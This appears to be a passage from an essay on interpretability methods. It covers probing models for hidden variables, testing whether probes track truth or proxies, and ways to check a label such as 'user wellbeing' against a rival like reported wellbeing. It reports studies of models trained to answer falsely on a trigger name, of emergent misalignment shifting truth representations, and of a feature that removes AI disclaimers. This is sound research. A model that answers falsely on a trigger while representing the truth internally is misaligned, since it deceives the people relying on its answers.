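The theorems concern methods designed to recover hidden variables. An ordinary predictor might also learn such variables if they help it predict. Jin and Rinard (2024) tested this in *Latent Causal Probing* with a language model trained on a million short programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. For each program, the model received the starting and final grids but none of the steps in between. They then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock from the model's activations at each step.

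A powerful probe could succeed even if the activations only recorded the program so far, because it could learn the rules and track the robot itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe under false rules that swapped the meanings of the three movement commands, so that "turn right" might make the robot turn left. These rules are just as easy to learn, so a probe working only from a record of the program should do equally well with either set.

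The largest probe was right about 51% of the time under the true rules, around 15 percentage points more than under the false ones. This comparison used only steps where the training data determine the robot's state. Training programs had at least six commands, so the data never directly showed where the robot was after two or three, and strange rules could fit the data there as well as the true ones. With only one training example, for instance, "put marker" might mean "jump to a random place" and "turn right" might mean "go back, put down a marker and then turn right".

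At these undetermined steps the probe was more accurate, at about 58%, but its advantage over the false rules was only 7 points, so accuracy alone would have been misleading about where the model's representation was better. The remaining advantage suggests that training somewhat favours the ordinary meaning even where the data permit others, which supports the argument from shared language. But a probe can't show whether the model uses what it represents, and an advantage of 7 to 15 points is far from showing that the model has a complete map of the robot's movements.

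### Whether networks track the truth when they give false answers

If a network represented whether sentences were true, separately from its answers, people might read the value of "User 212 is doing well" from that representation. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for such a representation in models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". For example, with "Bob" in the prompt, a model would accept 37 + 15 = 62, because it had learned to add one to the first digit of the correct sum. They trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions.

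The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the correct answer was also the answer the model would give, so the probes could have learned to detect either. In prompts with Bob's name, the two can differ. On those prompts the best probe mostly tracked the correct answer, recovering 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It still recovered 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

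Probes on the middle layers generally tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. A researcher who chose a late layer could find a quantity that agreed with the truth on all of Alice's questions and name it "truth", even though it tracked the model's upcoming answer.

This is good evidence that a network can represent the truth separately from its own answer. It is weaker evidence about human simulators, because people know the answers to all these questions. The models also learned to make the mistakes only after they had learned from ordinary text, which probably made it easier for them to keep representing the truth.

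Later experiments have found other things that models represent without stating. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. They recovered the word from the model's internals, but methods that used only its outputs also recovered it.

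In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters and tested it on claims those people would have believed but we now know are false. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training on a character's answers moved such claims up by only 0.05, although the model took on the character's identity in 98% of tests. The model therefore seems to have played the part without changing what it represents as true.

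Training can also change the representation itself. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In the Llama version tested, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, so a probe for truth would be a less reliable check on that model's answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. One of their results fits this possibility. After the role-play training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, well above the average false statement. We would expect this if the probe gave higher scores to false claims that many people once made.

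Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a clearer case of a probe that tracks a proxy in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes got almost all similar statements right and almost all negative ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", wrong. A probe would behave this way if it tracked whether the city and the country belong together and ignored the word "not". Probes on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

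Other researchers disagree about how far to trust even the better probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well to new kinds of statement, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested 16 models, concludes that simple true-or-false probes find proxies that only partly reflect truth. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, blame the models more than the probes. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements, and trained new probes on the altered versions. The new probes separated true from false statements less well as the wording became more unusual, even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

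"User 212 is doing well" is also harder than most sentences in these experiments, because a predictor has to infer whether it is true. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for truth work best on facts a model can recall, and much less well when the model has to combine several intermediate results.

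## How to test a name against a rival proxy

A researcher who finds something like wellbeing in a predictor's activations still has to show that it is wellbeing and not a proxy. The four views disagree about whether any test can show this. Supporters of the causal-role view expect interchange interventions to distinguish wellbeing from the proxy, while sceptics expect the wrong name to pass too. In the app example, either side can be right, because the result depends on which users the researcher picks.

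### Swapping values between users

The graph predicts 0.9 for a user who is doing well and 0.4 for one who isn't, but the network's forecast depends on the check-in answer. Suppose User 212 is unwell but ticked "fine". A researcher runs the network on another user, replaces the internal quantity named "user wellbeing" with its value for User 212, and lets the network finish. The graph predicts 0.4 because User 212 is unwell, but the network outputs 0.9 because she ticked "fine". The name "user wellbeing" therefore fails the test.

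The name passes whenever the source (the user who supplies the new value) has a report that matches her wellbeing. The other user doesn't affect the result, because the swap replaces their value.

| Source users | "User wellbeing" passes | "Reported wellbeing" passes |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from all 1,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Only the 950 whose report matches their wellbeing | 100% | 100% |
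| Only the 50 whose report doesn't match | 0% | 100% |

Every row uses the same network and alignment map. The 50 contrast cases are evidence against the wrong name. The first row alone seems to support that name strongly, because researchers who study large networks often have to accept less than 95%.

Keeping only the inputs that the network answers correctly is a common precaution, but it can remove all the contrast cases. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) take this precaution in *Bucketing the Good Apples* so that the network's ordinary mistakes don't count against an interpretation. This is sensible in their tasks, where the right answers are known independently. But if the app's researcher used the graph to decide which forecasts were correct, she would throw out all 50 contrast cases as mistakes, and the wrong name would score 100%.

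She also needs both kinds of contrast case. For the 40 unwell users who ticked "fine", the internal quantity is always high, so every swap gives 0.9. A quantity that was high for every user would give the same result. Swaps from the 10 users who are well but reported low wellbeing give 0.4, which rules this out.

Even with all 50 users, the test distinguishes wellbeing from only one rival. If users tick whatever makes them look good, the same swaps also fit the name "how well the user wants to appear".

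### What contrast cases cost

Finding contrast cases requires learning how users are actually doing. If the mismatch rate is 5%, finding ten cases takes about 200 interviews with randomly chosen users.

A second source, even a poor one, reduces the number of interviews needed. Suppose the company has sleep logs that are right about wellbeing 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the check-in's. The logs and the check-in will disagree for about 230 users, of whom 40 are contrast cases. Interviewing only users from this group, the company needs about 58 interviews to find ten contrast cases.

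The clinician who interviews users has to be more accurate than the check-in. Suppose she is wrong about 5% of users, and her errors are independent of the users' own. She will disagree with the check-in on 95 users, but half of these disagreements will be her own mistakes rather than real contrast cases. A network that computed wellbeing would then pass only about half of the swaps from these users. If she were wrong about 1% of users, it would pass 84%.

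Inputs that differ in only one respect are sometimes hard to find. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a similar problem in a dataset of celebrity face photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. Vectors trained to stand for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added moustaches. Photographs with a necktie and no beard, or a beard and no necktie, would help to separate the names.

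A matched pair of images is hard to find because two handwritten digits also differ in style and stroke width. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) instead pairs images that are as close as possible in the network's own representation. Matching is easier with text because an engineer can change one word. For example, she could change User 212's recorded answer from "fine" to "low" without affecting how User 212 feels. The internal quantity would change too, but that doesn't show that it only records the answer, because a good estimate of wellbeing should also fall when the only available evidence gets worse.

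### A mistaken estimate or an accurate record

A defender of the name "user wellbeing" can similarly say that the internal quantity is an estimate of wellbeing that is wrong about the users in the 50 contrast cases. Swaps can't refute this, because if the estimate always equals the report, the names "estimated wellbeing" and "reported wellbeing" both pass every swap test.

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the 1980s Jerry Fodor discussed a person who thinks "horse" when she sees a horse, but also when she sees a cow on a dark night. The second thought seems to be a mistake. But if a thought means whatever causes it, hers means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she is never wrong. In the app, the corresponding disjunction is "well and says so, or unwell and says otherwise", which amounts to "ticked 'fine'".

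Fred Dretske suggested that a thought gets its meaning during a learning period, and that mistakes are possible only afterwards. Fodor objected that a cow seen on a dark night during the learning period would also have caused the thought "horse". This objection applies to the app if the training data contained mismatched users from the start.

Fodor's own answer was that the mistake depends on the correct use, but not the reverse. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. In the app, wellbeing affects the internal quantity only through the report. When a discount weakens the link between wellbeing and the report, the quantity still follows the report. But if the quantity stopped following the report, wellbeing would no longer affect it, so by Fodor's standard the quantity is about the report.

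The same reasoning might seem to show that a thought about a horse is about an image on the retina, since a horse that someone sees affects her thoughts only through such images. One reply is that no single image or sound is essential, because she can also recognise a horse from behind, by its whinny, or because a farmer tells her it is there. This suggests testing whether the app's internal quantity responds to evidence about wellbeing other than the report.

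### Adding further evidence

The researcher keeps the check-in answer fixed and gives the predictor better evidence about how the user is doing. The variable should change if it estimates wellbeing, but not if it only records the answer.

Of the 650 users who ticked "fine", 610 are doing well. Suppose a sleep log, a friend's message and a clinician's note are each right about wellbeing 80% of the time, with independent errors, and all three suggest that User 212 is unwell.

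| What the predictor has been given | Estimate that she is doing well | Record that she ticked "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer | 94% | 100% |
| Her answer and the sleep log | 79% | 100% |
| Her answer, the log and the message | 49% | 100% |
| All four | 19% | 100% |

Evidence about the answer's reliability should also help distinguish an estimate from a record. If the predictor is given evidence that User 212 ticked "fine" to get a discount, an estimate should depend less on her answer, but a record of the answer should stay the same.

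The app's predictor has some evidence beyond the ticked answer, because its inputs also show who is up late. Suppose 30 of the 40 unwell users who ticked "fine" are late-night users, so that among users who ticked "fine", 88% of the late-night users and 97.5% of the others are doing well. A fine-grained estimate of wellbeing would differ between these groups, but the internal quantity is the same for both, which suggests that it records the answer they ticked.

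But the internal quantity takes only two values, and "high" is the better guess for both groups, so the best two-valued estimate equals the report for every user in the app. No experiment with these inputs can distinguish the estimate from the report. In the table, the friend's message is the first evidence strong enough to change a two-valued estimate, because it lowers the probability below 50%.

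One version of the test doesn't require knowing how any particular user is doing. The company could offer the discount to a random half of a large group of users. If the discount is too small to affect wellbeing, about 62% of users in each half will be doing well. Suppose the offer raises the share who report high wellbeing from 65% to 80%. The average of a variable that records these reports then rises by the same 15 points. A calibrated estimate of wellbeing that takes the offer into account still averages about 62% in both halves.

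The test works only if the predictor receives the offer as an input and has seen enough offers to learn their effect. It can't confirm a name by itself, because other quantities, such as the user's age, would also have the same average in both halves.

### When further evidence misleads

The check-in answer has to be in the predictor's input and stay fixed. If it is missing, a bad sleep log lowers both the chance that the user is well and the chance that she will tick "fine", so an estimate of wellbeing and a prediction of her answer move together.

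An estimate may also stay the same because the predictor can't interpret the new evidence. The researcher therefore needs a positive control, a case where she knows the test should detect something. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes one for a method that identifies which internal features matter to a judgement of sentiment. A score near zero could mean that the method had failed or that the test was insensitive, so the study first checks that deleting the only emotional word from a sentence changes the model's output in the expected direction. For the app, the researcher could check that the sleep log changes the predictor's probability that the user is tired. If it does, but the estimate for "doing well" stays the same, the result is much more informative.

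The test works least well against a human simulator, a quantity that computes what a reviewer would conclude about User 212. This quantity also responds to the sleep log, the message and the note. It differs from an estimate of wellbeing only when the predictor has evidence that reviewers would misread, and then reviewers can't say which way the quantity should move. Further evidence can therefore rule out a quantity that only records the report without showing that the name "user wellbeing" is right.

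### Checking the wording

A predictor that reasons in sentences can take further evidence in a question. Bengio and colleagues propose several related checks for the Scientist AI, including pairs of queries that differ in one respect (minimal pairs). The examples below apply these untested proposals to User 212.

| Check | Example | What it can expose | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact against claim | "She was doing well in March" and "She said she was doing well in March" | A variable that is just the report | The report with a fixed discount, such as 94% for everyone who ticked "fine" |
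| Paraphrase and translation | "She was in good shape in March", or the same sentence in Spanish | A variable tied to particular words | The report |
| Entailment and contradiction | "She was severely depressed in March" | A variable that follows the report when its opposite follows other evidence | A whole family of sentences that follow the report |
| Facts in an unfamiliar form | A factual question about something that appears in the data mostly as people's claims | A predictor that goes back to repeating claims | Any proxy that gives plausible answers, unless someone knows the true ones |

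The contradiction check could reveal a problem if the Predictor gave a 100% probability to User 212 doing well and 30% to her being severely depressed. These probabilities can't both be right if the two sentences exclude each other.

The first three checks are a good place to start because they need no labels for wellbeing. The fact-and-claim check needs further evidence, because a variable that subtracts a fixed six points from every favourable report looks different from the report but contains no information about which users are unwell.

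### What tests of labels have found

Researchers have tested many names for parts of real networks, and names based only on what activates those parts have often done badly. In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to name about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. They scored each name by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activity on ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random.

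*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels with very high scores on new sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of the words and phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also on a sentence about Philadelphia.

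Random sampling helps explain the high scores. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. If none does, the wrong label can get a perfect score. Their method chooses examples from everything the label covers, so about half of them would contain "2001" and expose the error.

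They also tested the labels by swapping neuron values between prompts. For instance, if some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model output 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons whose activity correlated with the concept had much more effect, so the model did contain relevant information. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that the labels were bad and that individual neurons were also a poor choice of unit.

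Some studies still accept labels without a demanding contrast. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts a label as confirmed if the neuron responds to at least 80% of images of the named thing. Its "snowy mountain" neuron responded to 95% of snowy mountain images, but also to 53% of other images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common criterion by which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify inputs by that concept. The app's internal quantity would meet this criterion for wellbeing with 95% accuracy.

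Researchers can also test the scoring method. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) takes a correct label and doubles the set of inputs it covers by adding random ones, which should lower its score. A method that gives both versions the same score can't detect a label that is too broad. But a good proxy is harder to tell apart from the right name than a random extension is, because it agrees with the right name in most cases.

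### Testing what a feature does

Later work has compared labels based on what activates a feature with labels based on how it affects the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on text about business and competition but makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

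The researchers tested labels for features from four language models. A label passed the input test if sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than neutral sentences did. For the output test, they amplified the feature, and a language model had to use the label to pick the resulting text from three sets, so chance was one in three. Labels based on inputs usually did better on the input test, labels based on outputs usually did better on the output test, and combinations generally did best on both.

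For 100 features, they also compared pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. In 13% of cases, the two descriptions had no clear relation. Passing a test on each side therefore didn't leave just one possible name, partly because both tests were easy to pass.

Other studies also provide evidence that a feature's activations are a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose activations fitted a concept were often ineffective at steering a model towards it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents looked for a feature for Portuguese. Many of the features they chose distinguished Portuguese from other text, but only a few reliably made the model write it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is a partial exception, because leaving out the score for a feature's effect on outputs made little difference to how well the chosen features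 steered. A label based on activations can therefore be right about a feature's effect, but researchers have to check that effect separately.

One check of a name may not be enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature whose label concerned a model's disclaimers that it is an AI. When they amplified it in a small Qwen model, the model stopped giving disclaimers and wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though most of the text wasn't fully coherent. They found a clearer switch in a Gemma model, which began to speak as "we". They screened 50 features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent switch, so such cases may be uncommon, but they attribute that result to the text becoming incoherent when they steered strongly enough.

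Even perfect output tests could not show which name fits the app's variable, because we would expect the same effect on the forecast whether it represents user wellbeing or reported wellbeing. The difference is in what determines the variable's value, so a test of its effects must also include contrast cases.

Training explanations to match a network doesn't avoid the problem either. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee et al., 2025) uses interchange interventions to train a system that explains a classifier's decisions in words. But it also trains the system's language model on explanations people wrote, because no explanations from the classifier itself are available. If the classifier uses a proxy, the system may still learn to give the reason people expect.

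### Finding where a name holds

A name can be right for some inputs and wrong for others, which an average score hides. Li and colleagues propose a method similar to the search for groups of examples in the 2021 study of quantified sentences. Their method connects two inputs if swaps in both directions succeed, and looks for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. It then trains a classifier to predict which group, or "bucket", a new input belongs to.

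One example is a network that computes "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. A search for a representation of the final answer found a place partway through the network where swaps succeeded about 78% of the time. But that place tracked only C, which equals the final answer whenever "A and B" is false.

A perfect copy of C would score about 81%. If C is true for the source, the causal model and the network both give "true" after the swap. If C is false, the causal model uses the source's value of "A and B", while the network uses the base's. These two values agree 62.5% of the time, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125. The method separated the inputs by whether "A and B" was true, which showed what was missing from the name.

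The researchers also tested a Gemma model on prompts that listed ten people filling containers and then asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last. When a classifier used the model's internal features to select new inputs, swaps on those inputs succeeded 98% of the time. "Position in the list" was therefore a good name under a condition that researchers could state and check.

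Success within a bucket can also be very weak evidence for a name. Li and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the language spoken in a city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time between two English-speaking cities or two Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so swapping a quantity the model ignores would also succeed. Only swaps between cities with different languages test the name "language", and most of those failed.

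In the app, the method would connect all 950 users whose reports match their wellbeing and leave the 50 contrast cases unconnected. Because the method tolerates some noise, it could put nine of the contrast cases in the same bucket as the 950, since 98% of the pairs in that group would still be connected. If contrast cases made up less than about 1% of users, everyone could end up in a single bucket, and the name would appear to hold for every user.

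The classifier could still save the company money. After interviewing a sample of users, the company could use the classifier to find others whose reports are likely to be wrong, and interview them first. But someone has to supply the true values for the sample, and the method only tests a name that someone has already proposed.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that don't require anyone to label contrast cases. The costs below are for a company that can't find out how its users are really doing.

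1. Define the name and its strongest rival precisely enough that each has a value for every user. For "user wellbeing", this means choosing a period and deciding whose judgement counts. It rules out names too vague to fail, and it costs no more without labels.

2. If the predictor takes sentences, check its answers across paraphrases, contradictions, and pairs of facts and claims. This rules out variables tied to particular words and variables that are simply the report. It needs no labels, but a consistent proxy can pass.

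3. Run swaps with randomly chosen sources, then repeat them with nonsense names and random directions as controls. This rules out quantities that the network stores but doesn't use, and it can expose an alignment map that makes almost anything pass. Sutter and colleagues give the reason for the controls: parasite features show that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. The company can use the check-in answers as its values here, but it then learns nothing about whether the name should be "user wellbeing" or "reported wellbeing".

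4. Repeat the swaps with contrast cases of both kinds. This rules out a name that doesn't fit the quantity's values, but only in comparison with the rivals that the cases separate. Without labels, the company can't do this for individual users. It can use a random offer to compare group averages, at the cost of running an experiment on its users and assuming that the offer doesn't affect their wellbeing.

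5. Keep the proxy fixed, add better evidence about the named quantity, and include a positive control. This can rule out a bare record of the proxy. Without labels, the company can check whether the quantity moves in a sensible direction, but not whether it reaches the right value. A human simulator can still pass.

6. Sort the inputs into buckets and add any conditions to the name. This rules out using the name where it is known to fail. Without labels, the company has only the check-in answers to use as values of wellbeing, so every swap passes and all 1,000 users end up in one bucket.
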